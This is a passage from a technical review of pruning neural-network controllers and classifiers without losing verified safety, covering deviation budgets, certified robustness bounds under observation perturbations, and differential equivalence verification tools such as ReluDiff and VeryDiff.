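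It is useful to separate comparing two networks from closed-loop reachability analysis, because the comparison is an open-loop problem. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that closed-loop reachability is limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and that its overestimates grow with the size of the network. Habeeb and colleagues compared controllers with 900 to 1,600 hidden neurons each. They could usually find quickly that two networks were too far apart, but proving that two were close enough took longer.

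Measuring the deviation on samples takes much less computation but doesn't bound the deviation between them. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) replaces a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every moment with a neural network. It computes which states the system can reach under the network, then widens that set by a continuous-time version of the sum above. The theorem is sound, but in one example the paper sets the network's error to 0.19, the largest value on a grid of 99,472 training points. The error between those points could be larger, so the resulting sets aren't guaranteed to contain the original controller's trajectories, although the paper says they are.

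### Building the tolerance into the original controller

One can also fix the allowed deviation first and design the original controller to tolerate it. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do this for model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. They treat the error of the network that will replace the planner as a disturbance of at most $\varepsilon$ in every action. The planner then has to keep a distance from the limits that grows with each step of the plan. For the state $n$ steps ahead it is

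$$\frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\, L_u\, \varepsilon,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_u$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics in the state and in the action. This is the same sum as before, except that $L_x$ describes the system without a controller's corrections. It is often above 1, so a long plan can require so much distance from the limits that no plan is left. Replanning at every step keeps the real error from growing in the same way.

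To prove that the network stays within $\varepsilon$ between the training points, they use the fact that neither controller can change arbitrarily fast. If the error at every training point is at most $\varepsilon_D$, it is enough that every state has a suitable training point within a distance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}},$$

where the denominator adds the Lipschitz constants of the planner and the network. This closes the gap left by testing on a grid, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\varepsilon_D$ is 0.02 and both Lipschitz constants are 5. Then the distance is 0.008, and covering a range of 1 in each of four state variables takes about 16 million points, if distance means the largest difference in any one variable. The planner's behaviour can also change abruptly where different constraints take over, so the training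 point has to lie on the same side of such a change. And the guarantee is only as good as the Lipschitz constants, which engineers often estimate numerically.

The guarantee from Alsmeier and colleagues covers any controller whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of the planner's, including a pruned one, though they don't prune any networks themselves. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the trained network's output is proven to stay within 0.06 of the planner's, pruning can move the output by up to another 0.04.

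### From a deviation budget to a pruning rule

Shamrai suggests using the bounds to prune as much as possible while keeping the control error within a fixed limit, but doesn't give a procedure for doing so. The results above are enough to construct one.

The first step is to find the budget $D$, the largest deviation the closed loop can tolerate. If $r$ is below 1 and the original's trajectories stay at least $\alpha$ away from the unsafe states, any $D$ below $\alpha(1-r)/L$ is small enough. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$, $LD$ can be almost 0.01. With $r = 1.1$ and a run of 50 steps, $LD$ has to stay below about 0.00009, and pruning is probably hopeless. A reachability tool will usually find a larger budget. The procedure is to let the original controller's output vary by $\pm D$ at every step and find the largest $D$ for which the proof succeeds. Bisection works for $D$, though not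 for sparsity, because a system that is safe for one value of $D$ is safe for every smaller one.

The budget then replaces the closed-loop property during pruning:

1. Compute $C_k$ for every layer, using the norms of the absolute values so that the constants stay valid whatever one deletes.
2. Rank all weights by $C_k |w|$, the bound on the deviation from deleting $w$ alone, and delete them from the bottom up while $\sum_k C_k \|\delta W_k\|$ is at most $D$. This needs no verifier.
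3. Continue in batches. After each batch, have a verifier compute the deviation from the original network, not from the previous version, over all the states that the closed-loop proof covers. Keep the batch if the deviation is at most $D$, and undo it otherwise.
4. Stop when no batch passes. The last network kept is within the budget, so the closed-loop proof applies to it.

Step 2 differs from magnitude pruning in how it compares layers. Apart from the biases, $C_k$ is the product of all the other layers' norms, so it is large for a layer whose own norm is small. A weight of 0.1 in a layer with a norm of 0.5 therefore counts for more than the same weight in a layer with a norm of 5.

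The norm of $\delta W_k$ also depends on where the deleted weights are. Deleting fifty weights of 0.01 that all lie in different rows and columns gives a norm of 0.01, the same as deleting one of them. If all fifty are in one row, the norm is about 0.07, because their effects add up in one neuron. For the same number of weights, spreading the deletions out therefore uses less of the budget than removing whole neurons.

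If the network is still too large when the procedure stops, retraining may bring a smaller version back within the budget. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, compute the deviation between the original and compressed networks, retrain the compressed one on outputs shifted to reduce that deviation, and repeat. They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier whose weights they had rounded. For ten test images, the average deviation fell from 0.42–0.83 to 0.06–0.15, and accuracy rose from 91% to 98%, the original level. Their program also returns a network if it runs out of time, so one has to check that the final deviation is within the budget.

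With the braking policy's margin of 0.03 as the budget, step 2 deletes nothing, because the smallest bound for any deletion is 0.202. Step 3 tries one weight at a time, keeps the 0.1 and both weights on the speed, and deletes the −1 on the distance. Deleting either weight on the speed would also have been safe, but the budget can't be used to show this because it doesn't account for the direction in which the output moves.

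## The claim that pruning cannot hurt certified robustness

The deviation budget covers the case where the original and the pruned controller receive the same state. Real sensors are imprecise, so a controller must also handle slightly wrong states, and pruning may change how strongly it reacts to them. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the damage that wrong observations can do and proves that deleting weights never raises this limit. This result is weaker than the paper's claim that pruning "never makes the policy less robust", because the damage itself can still grow while staying within the limit.

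### A policy that observes the wrong state

The setting comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which added an adversary to the Markov decision process. In each step the system is in a state $s$, but the policy receives $\nu(s)$, which the adversary picks from a set $B(s)$ of states close to $s$. The policy chooses an action for $\nu(s)$, and the system then moves on from $s$. For example, a car with a GPS error plans its route from the wrong place and may hit a wall. The adversary can represent a person or the worst error the sensors could make.

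Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from $s$ with correct observations, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and $\tilde V(s)$ the same total under the most harmful adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\max_s \{V(s) - \tilde V(s)\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}.$$

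The policies sample each action from a probability distribution that depends on the observation. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step. If an error in the observation barely changes the action probabilities, the adversary can't do much harm.

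### Norms that deletions cannot raise

Pedley and colleagues bound that distance using only the sizes of the weight matrices. If an observation is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a ReLU network's output moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times the product of the layers' spectral norms. Zeroing an entry can raise a spectral norm, so they replace it with two larger quantities that can't rise. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The other quantity combines the largest column sum $\|W\|_1$ and the largest row sum $\|W\|_\infty$ of the absolute values. They take the smaller of the two for each layer and multiply the results:

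$$\tilde L = \prod_k \min\big\{\|W_k\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_k\|_1 \|W_k\|_\infty}\big\}, \qquad \max_s\{V(s) - \tilde V(s)\} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon.$$

Pruning does not change $\alpha$, $c$ or $\varepsilon$ and can only lower $\tilde L$, so it can only lower the bound. The constant $c$ converts a change in the network's output into a change in the action probabilities. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution centered on the network's output, with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, then $c = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$.

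For policies that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, they set $c$ to 1/4, which is too small. Take two actions with equal scores, raise one score by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1. The probability of the first action rises from 0.5 to 0.5498, a change of 0.0498, but the stated bound is 0.0354. With $c = \sqrt 2/4$ the bound is correct, and pruning still can't raise it.

### Sensitivity can rise while the bound falls

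A network with two hidden neurons is enough to separate the bound from the thing it bounds. Let

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.9\,\text{ReLU}(x).$$

For positive $x$ the two terms nearly cancel, so the output is $0.1x$, and an error in $x$ changes it by only a tenth as much. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weight, 0.9, and leaves $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which is ten times as sensitive.

Suppose $f(x)$ is the average action of a policy with $\sigma = 0.1$, the value Pedley and colleagues use in their experiments, and the observation can be off by 0.1:

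| | Original | 0.9 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product $\tilde L$ | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Proved limit on the change in action probabilities | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| True slope for positive $x$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| True largest change in action probabilities | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Both limits are valid, since the true values lie below them. But pruning lowers the limit by a quarter while the true change grows almost tenfold, so the policy becomes less robust even though the limit is less pessimistic. The norms don't depend on the signs of the weights, so the limit is calculated as if the two neurons' effects added up.

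Pedley and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They call the bound loose and offer a sharper one based on the network's actual slope at each state, but they note that pruning can raise this sharper bound. In the example it would rise tenfold. That caveat is hard to reconcile with their statement that "sparsity cannot reduce adversarial resilience", and the network in the example is a counterexample to that statement.

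Experiments are needed to show how often trained controllers depend on such cancellations. Most networks have weights of both signs, so some cancellation is normal. Training for robustness may even encourage it, because the objective penalises large changes in the output, however the network avoids them.

The bound is also far too high to be useful for the policies in the experiments. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes $\alpha$ about 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. With this discounting, every policy's return lies between $-100 R_{\max}$ and $100 R_{\max}$, so the gap can never exceed $200 R_{\max}$. The bound is informative only if it is below $200 R_{\max}$, which requires the adversary to change the action probabilities by no more than about 1%.

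For Hopper, one of the test tasks, each of the 11 observed numbers can be off by up to 0.075. The proof measures the error by its Euclidean length, so $\varepsilon$ must be $0.075\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.25. The bound then rules something out only if the norm product is below 0.01. A 256-by-256 layer, the size used in the paper, contributes a factor of more than 10 at the start of training if its weights form an unscaled random orthogonal matrix, even though its spectral norm is 1. Pruning half the weights might lower the bound a great deal and still leave it far too high to rule anything out.

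### A robust policy can still crash

Even a tight bound on $V - \tilde V$ would not measure how good $V$ is. Setting every weight to zero makes the network output the same action whatever it observes. Its norm product is then zero, and the adversary can't hurt it. In cart-pole, such a policy pushes the cart the same way every time and drops the pole. In the braking example, only the bias of −0.05 remains, and the vehicle never brakes.

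A single deletion can have the same effect. Deleting the 0.1 weight from the braking policy lowers the norm product from 1.005 to 1 and reduces the true sensitivity by the same amount. The policy becomes slightly more robust, but it no longer brakes for an obstacle when the vehicle is moving slowly.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which insensitivity does help. In a world with three states, the policy that is best with correct observations gets no reward once the adversary swaps the observed states. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random is unaffected and still gets some reward. Whether insensitivity helps therefore depends on what the policy can achieve without reliable observations.

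If a system has finitely many states, one can calculate $\tilde V$ for the pruned policy directly. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating the update

$$\tilde V(s) \leftarrow \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a)(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

converges to the true value under the worst adversary. The norms of the weights play no part in this, so cancellations don't distort the result. A similar calculation would fit into the prune-and-check loop described earlier. If the adversary chooses the observation at each step, a model checker can compute the highest collision probability that any sequence of choices produces. A requirement such as "at most 1%, even with faulty sensors" then becomes something the loop can check after each deletion.

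### The cost of pruning in the three-term bound

Pedley and colleagues do account for lost performance in another theorem. They compare the pruned policy under attack with some reference policy $\bar\pi$, for example the best possible one, and call the difference in expected reward the regret. Write $J$ for the expected total reward without an attack and $\tilde J$ for the total under the worst attack, and let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the weights before and after pruning. Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits the regret into three parts:

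$$J(\bar\pi) - \tilde J(\theta') = \underbrace{[J(\bar\pi) - J(\theta)]}_{\text{original's shortfall}} + \underbrace{[J(\theta) - J(\theta')]}_{\text{loss from pruning}} + \underbrace{[J(\theta') - \tilde J(\theta')]}_{\text{damage from the attack}}.$$

Pruning doesn't affect the first part. The second is at most $\alpha c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{par}} \|\theta - \theta'\|$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{par}}$ measures how sensitive the output is to weight changes along the path from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The third is at most $\alpha c \tilde L \varepsilon$, as before. As pruning continues, $\|\theta - \theta'\|$ grows and $\tilde L$ shrinks, so the total may be lowest at some intermediate sparsity.

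This also gives a reason to prefer magnitude pruning, since removing the smallest weights keeps $\|\theta - \theta'\|$ as small as possible for a given number of deletions. But the argument concerns the sum of two upper bounds, both of which contain the very large factor $\alpha$. The sparsity that minimizes this sum may not be the one at which the policy performs best under attack. In the two-neuron example, the loss from pruning and the sensitivity to attack can both rise, so there may be no trade-off.

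### What happened in the simulated robots

The experiments tested the theory on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional model of a running animal. Each policy had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained for 50 million steps. Pruning began a quarter of the way through training and removed weights in small batches as training continued.

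Four kinds of attack altered the observations at every step. One added random errors. A value-guided attack searched for the observation that the policy's own value estimate scored lowest. MAD sought the largest change in the action distribution, and Robust Sarsa sought the action with the worst estimated long-term result.

The baseline was an unpruned network trained with a penalty for changing its action probabilities when the observation shifts. This makes it a demanding comparison, because the baseline was already robust by design. For each pruning method, they report the "sweet spot", the sparsity with the highest average of normal reward and reward under attack, both relative to the baseline. For magnitude pruning the averages over five training runs were:

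| Task | Sparsity | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

The summary calls this "up to 25% higher certified robustness" with at least 95% of the normal reward. The pruned policies did earn more under these attacks, but the improvement isn't certified, because a better attack might do more damage. On Hopper, pruning helped much less against the value-guided attack than against MAD and Robust Sarsa, so the size of the improvement already depends on the attack.

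The theorem doesn't explain the improvement either. It compares two networks with the same surviving weights, but here training continued between deletions and could make those weights larger. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect an upward trend with fluctuations rather than a steady rise.

Some of the paper's figures don't fit its explanation. By that explanation, magnitude pruning should do best because it changes the weights least, but random pruning at its sweet spot had the highest average reward under attack on all three tasks, between 1.33 and 1.37. According to the text, the sweet spots are 30–50% for Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, and magnitude pruning consistently finds these ranges, but the table lists 70% and 90%.

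Picking the best of many sparsity levels after the fact also makes the results look better than they are. If pruning had no effect and the rewards varied by chance, the best level would still tend to beat the baseline. The runs also varied a lot. On Walker2d, the worst run with magnitude pruning earned 0.53 of the baseline reward under attack, averaged over the attacks. With a variant that lets deleted weights keep learning, the figure was 0.22. A deployed controller is a single trained network, so it could do much worse than the average over five.

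Still, these experiments are a good reason to try moderate pruning on a controller that faces sensor errors.

### Certified classifiers before and after pruning

Researchers have measured certificates before and after pruning, but for image classifiers rather than policies. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network gives the right answer and a verifier proves that no small change to the pixels can alter that answer. High certified accuracy generally requires certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the worst loss those changes can cause.

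Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, trained such classifiers, pruned them and then retrained the remaining weights. They compared magnitude pruning with their own method, HYDRA, which chooses the weights to delete by their effect on the robust training loss. Each weight gets an importance score. The network runs with only the highest-scoring weights, but gradient descent adjusts all the scores, including those of the weights left out. Random starting scores generally gave worse results than magnitude pruning, so HYDRA starts with scores proportional to the weights.

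For a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, the results were as follows. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent:

| Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 / 46.8 | 62.5 / 46.8 |
| 90% | 46.9 / 35.3 | 54.8 / 41.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 / 24.0 | 50.7 / 38.3 |
| 99% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 27.0 / 24.9 |

Pruning can lower certified accuracy, and choosing which weights to remove with robustness in mind limits the loss. But the table doesn't contradict the theorem, because most of the loss is in ordinary accuracy. Without pruning, the verifier could certify 75% of the correct answers. After magnitude pruning, the share was 75% at 90% sparsity, 82% at 95% and 100% at 99%. At 99% sparsity, however, the network is right on only one image in ten. The set has ten equally common categories, so this network is no more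 useful than the all-zero policy, which is perfectly robust because it always gives the same answer.

In other cases pruning helped. Removing 90% of the weights by magnitude pruning raised the certified accuracy of a larger network, trained with a different certified training method, from 45.5% to 46.9%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found more such gains and offered an explanation that involves the verifier as much as the network.

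Their explanation centres on unstable neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative within the region. A verifier must split cases or approximate to handle these neurons, and pruning tends to leave fewer of them. Pruning also tends to narrow interval bounds, since the width of a layer's output interval depends on the absolute values of its weights.

The two-neuron network shows how this can produce a certificate. For $x$ between 1 and 1.2, the original output lies between 0.1 and 0.12, but interval arithmetic ignores the cancellation and gives −0.08 to 0.3, so it can't prove that the output is positive. After pruning, the output is ten times as sensitive to $x$, but the true and computed ranges are both 1 to 1.2, so the proof succeeds.

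The most striking figures from Li and colleagues concern networks trained to resist attacks, without a certified loss. On CIFAR-10, removing 97% of the weights in the convolutional layers, with retraining, changed the results like this:

| | Unpruned | 97% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 82.4% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 68.6% | 55.4% |
| Certified accuracy | 1.5% | 23.5% |
| Verification time per image | 279 s | 135 s |

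After pruning, certified accuracy rose by 22 percentage points while accuracy under attack fell by 13. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these two measures, so it was between 1.5% and 68.6% before pruning and between 23.5% and 55.4% afterwards, and may have risen or fallen. For someone who needs a proof, the pruned network is still better, because a verifier can certify it on far more images within the 300 seconds allowed for each.

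Li and colleagues therefore penalize unstable neurons during training. If a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$, they measure its instability by $-l \cdot u$, which is positive only if zero lies strictly between the bounds and, for a given interval width, is largest when zero is in the middle. The penalty grows with this product and is weaker for neurons in important channels. After training, they delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, train again and repeat. With certified training, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 51.2%. The same procedure without the penalty reached 50.1%, so most of the gain came from repeated pruning and retraining.

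Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, report that very heavy pruning lowers the upper bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant but makes the classifier easier to fool. They attribute this to the condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix can stretch a vector, which pruning tends to raise. The condition number can't explain every case, because in the two-neuron network both matrices have a condition number of 1 before and after the deletion.

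Another part of their analysis is more useful here. A classifier's answer can't change as long as the input moves by less than

$$\frac{\text{lead of the top score over the next}}{\text{Lipschitz constant of that lead}}.$$

The certified distance is the lead (the margin in the margin rule) divided by the Lipschitz constant, and pruning can shrink both. If pruning halves the Lipschitz constant but cuts the lead to a quarter of its original value, the certified distance halves. The bound from Pedley and colleagues has no counterpart to the lead.

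### Training one network to survive several levels of pruning

HYDRA and the stability penalty each produce a pruned network for a chosen sparsity. CACTUS, a training method from 2025, is meant to produce a single set of weights that can be pruned to different levels afterwards without further training. For each batch of training images, it makes a pruned copy of the current network, with a sparsity drawn at random between 25% and 75%. It computes the ordinary and certified losses for both networks, averages them over the two, and updates the shared weights.

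The program chooses the deletions again for every batch, so the weights can't adapt to one particular pattern. A weight that is small at one point and is dropped from the copy still receives updates through the full network, and may return in the next copy. Training gradually concentrates what the certificates depend on in weights that pruning won't remove.

The main comparison is with SABR, a certified training method that takes no account of compression. The developers of CACTUS also reran HYDRA and the stability penalty. On CIFAR-10 with the larger of two permitted pixel changes, certified accuracy in percent was:

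| Method | Unpruned | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 29.1 | 31.3 | 26.3 |
| Stability penalty | 30.4 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| SABR, single weights removed | 35.1 | 34.5 | 31.7 |
| CACTUS, single weights removed | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.5 |
| SABR, whole channels removed | 35.1 | 33.6 | 22.4 |
| CACTUS, whole channels removed | 34.8 | 34.3 | 30.4 |

When pruning removes single weights, CACTUS is ahead of SABR by less than a point, which could be chance, since the results of three training runs had standard deviations of about one point. But when pruning removes 70% by whole channels, the case that matters most for small hardware, SABR loses over a third of its certified accuracy, while CACTUS loses about an eighth.

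With the smaller pixel change, CACTUS had a clear advantage at 70% pruning for both single weights (64.7% against 57.3%) and channels (61.6% against 54.9%). It slightly lowers certified accuracy in the unpruned network, and training took 416 minutes instead of 296. CACTUS also doesn't make extreme pruning safe. With 99% of the weights gone, its certified accuracy under the larger pixel change was 8.5%, compared with 5.7% for SABR.

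The comparison with the older methods is less reliable. Both reruns were supposed to start from a SABR network, yet even their unpruned versions scored about five points below SABR. *CTBench*, a benchmark that retested certified training methods under equal conditions, found that earlier comparisons had systematically used badly tuned settings. With proper tuning, almost every method beat its published results, by margins as large as the improvements reported for new methods. A lead of a few points over another method may therefore come from differences in tuning.

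The CACTUS paper tests the method only on image classifiers. To adapt it to a controller, one could replace the images with regions of states from the safety property, and the certified loss with a proved bound on how badly the output could violate the property in each region. Training would then push both the full network and its pruned copies towards satisfying the property.

Even if the claim were true, it would not prove that any particular pruned network keeps its verified safety properties, because the certified loss is only an average over training examples. Each pruned network must still be verified separately before deployment. At 70% sparsity, the CACTUS network pruned by removing individual weights still had no certificate for about two thirds of the test images.

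The exception is a copy whose outputs provably stay close to those of a network that already has a certificate. The margin rule then applies, and it can also refute robustness. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* points out that if one network's worst-case margin is negative by at least twice the output deviation, the other isn't robust either. A check that fails by this much on a small pruned network can therefore save the effort of trying to verify the large one.

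## Proving that a pruned network decides like the original

The margin rule requires a proof that pruning changes the output by less than a known amount over a whole region. For a controller that picks the highest-scoring action, a proof that the pruned network always picks the same action as the original would be even more useful. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that attempts both kinds of proof. The original network serves as the specification, so nobody has to define a correct decision.

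### Three kinds of equivalence

Let $f_1$ be the original network, $f_2$ the pruned one and $X$ a region of inputs. The networks are ε-equivalent on $X$ if

$$\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in X,$$

which means that the output deviation is below $\varepsilon$. They are Top-1 equivalent if they give the highest score to the same output for every $x$ in $X$.

The third kind of equivalence requires the pruned network to match the original's top output only where the original's confidence is at least a threshold $q$ between 0.5 and 1. Confidence is the probability that softmax assigns to the top output. Teuber and colleagues write the threshold as δ and call this δ-Top-1 equivalence.

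Neither of the first two kinds implies the other. Small changes to two close scores can reverse their order, and multiplying every score by ten makes the outputs very different but leaves the decisions the same.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) showed that deciding ε equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. A program can quickly check a suitable counterexample showing that two networks are not equivalent, but no known method can quickly confirm equivalence for every pair of equivalent networks. Deciding the confidence-based version is at least as hard.

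In the worst case, comparing a pruned network with its original is no easier than verifying the pruned network from scratch. Typical cases may be easier because the two networks share most of their weights.

### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Computing the range of each network's output and subtracting the ranges is a poor way to compare two networks, even identical ones. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) joined two copies of the same network and tried to prove with existing verifiers that the copies' outputs never differ. One verifier timed out after several hours, and another can't complete the proof however long it runs. Both verifiers approximate the copies separately, so they lose the information that the copies receive the same input.

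ReluDiff introduced differential verification, which pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network. It computes bounds on both neurons and on the difference between them, and propagates all three through the layers together. With this method, proving that two identical copies of a network decide alike takes less than a second.

Let $x$ be the values that enter a layer in the original and $y$ the values that enter it in the pruned network, and let $\Delta = x - y$. After the layer's weights and biases, the difference is

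$$(W_1 x + b_1) - (W_2 y + b_2) = W_1 \Delta + (W_1 - W_2)\,y + (b_1 - b_2).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The second adds the difference due to weights deleted in this layer, and is zero if none were deleted. Since both networks receive the same input, $\Delta$ starts at zero.

The ReLU comes next. Over the region, each neuron can be always on, always off, or unstable, so there are nine combinations:

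| Original neuron | Pruned neuron | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | zero |
| on | on | same as before the ReLU |
| on | off | the original's value |
| off | on | minus the pruned network's value |
| unstable | off | the original's value after the ReLU |
| off | unstable | minus the pruned network's value after the ReLU |
| on or unstable | unstable | between zero and the difference before the ReLU |
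| unstable | on | between zero and the difference before the ReLU |

The last two rows cover three combinations, where a verifier has to approximate. The bound in these rows is valid because the ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart.

A small network shows how much this helps. It has two inputs, $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x + 0.1u), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(u), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + 0.05\,h_2.$$

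Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.05 and the 0.1. The following table compares the two ways of bounding the difference.

| | Original | Pruned | Subtracting the ranges | Tracking the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ before the ReLU | −2 to 2.1 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| $h_1$ after the ReLU | 0 to 2.1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 to 2.15 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2.15 | 0 to 0.15 |

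In the output row, the difference in $h_1$ contributes up to 0.1 to the tracked difference, and the deleted weight of 0.05 contributes up to 0.05 because $h_2$ can be as large as 1. The tracked bound is therefore 0.15, which is also the true maximum, reached at $x = u = 1$. If the original network satisfies its property with a margin of 0.2, the tracked bound is small enough to prove that the pruned network satisfies it too, while the bound of 2.15 is too large.

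For the braking policy with its −1 weight on distance pruned, the same steps give the exact deviation, because the affected neuron is always active in both the original and pruned networks.

### From intervals to zonotopes

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. It proved 745 of them, while no other tool proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the approximation for unstable neurons.

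VeryDiff replaces their intervals with zonotopes, which track where a quantity's uncertainty comes from. A zonotope describes each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols that can each take any value from −1 to 1. An input between 0 and 1 becomes $0.5 + 0.5e_1$. Every later quantity that depends on this input contains the same $e_1$, so the shared part cancels when one such quantity is subtracted from another.

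The ReLU of an unstable neuron isn't a straight line, so the tool replaces it with a straight line plus a new symbol for the error. If it does this separately in each network, the two error symbols are unrelated and don't cancel when the networks are subtracted. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* with two copies of a network that has only two hidden neurons. Subtracting the separate zonotopes gives a difference between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference directly gives exactly zero. The paper's error term is twice as large as the usual formula requires. With the usual term, subtraction would give −0.5 to 0.5, which is still too wide to prove that the copies are identical.

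If the bounds are too loose for a proof, VeryDiff cuts the region in half and tries each half, because smaller regions have tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons. The 2025 version of *Revisiting Differential Verification* explains that the tool also tests the centre of each region, and the points where its bounds allow the largest violation, for counterexamples. VeryDiff is not complete, so it may never reach an answer for some pairs of networks.

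### How often the proofs succeed

The tests of ε equivalence most relevant to controllers used the 45 ACAS Xu networks with 5–30% of their neurons pruned. They checked whether every score stayed within 0.05 of the original network's score in the regions that the standard safety properties cover. A second set of tests used a digit classifier with 5% of its neurons pruned and $\varepsilon = 1$. Each tool had two minutes per query.

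| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: refuted | Digits: proved | Digits: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

The comparison used 306 ACAS Xu queries and 701 digit queries. The first two tools compared with VeryDiff are general-purpose verifiers, and NNEquiv is an earlier tool for checking equivalence. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit queries, probably because it begins with a strong search for them. An engineer might therefore run such a search first, then use VeryDiff on the pairs for which it finds no counterexample.

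In half of the ACAS Xu queries, pruning changed at least one score by 0.05 or more. As with any failed margin test, the pruned networks may still be safe, but equivalence at this tolerance can't be used to extend the original network's safety proof to them.

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff with difference tracking switched off. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on the digits, but only from 150 to 149 on ACAS Xu, where the version without tracking was usually a little faster on queries that both versions solved. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a tool can cut the region into pieces so small that even separate ranges are accurate enough. An image has 784 inputs, too many for this. Many controllers have only a handful of inputs, so they may gain little from difference tracking, although they can still benefit from VeryDiff's other improvements.

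The advantage also depends on how much the weights have changed. In a test on networks that tell two varieties of rice apart, tracking the difference gave a median speedup of more than 100 times when the total weight difference was below 20. The speedup shrank as the difference grew, and heavier pruning or more retraining makes the difference larger. The speedup was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, and Teuber and colleagues suggest making networks wider instead of deeper when planning to verify equivalence.

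### Why a bound on the difference doesn't prove equal decisions

VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases of Top-1 equivalence when it tracked tight bounds on the difference between the two networks. On one set of digit networks, it proved 885 cases with tracking and 895 without. On another, it proved 1,401 with tracking and 1,433 without.

To see why, let $g$ be the original network's lead, the gap between its top score and some other score. If pruning can change this gap by up to $D$, the pruned network's lead is at least $g - D$. Top-1 equivalence has to hold for every positive lead, including leads smaller than $D$, for which $g - D$ is negative. So no positive bound $D$, however small, can rule out a change of decision, and computing one only adds time.

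Equivalence often can't be proved because the two networks disagree on some inputs. If the original switches from "left" to "right" at position 0 and the pruned network switches at 0.01, they choose different actions between those positions. Pruning nearly always shifts these decision boundaries slightly, so Top-1 equivalence usually holds only in regions that contain no boundary.

The confidence threshold removes the states near the borders. If the original's confidence is at least $q$, its top score leads every other score by at least

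$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

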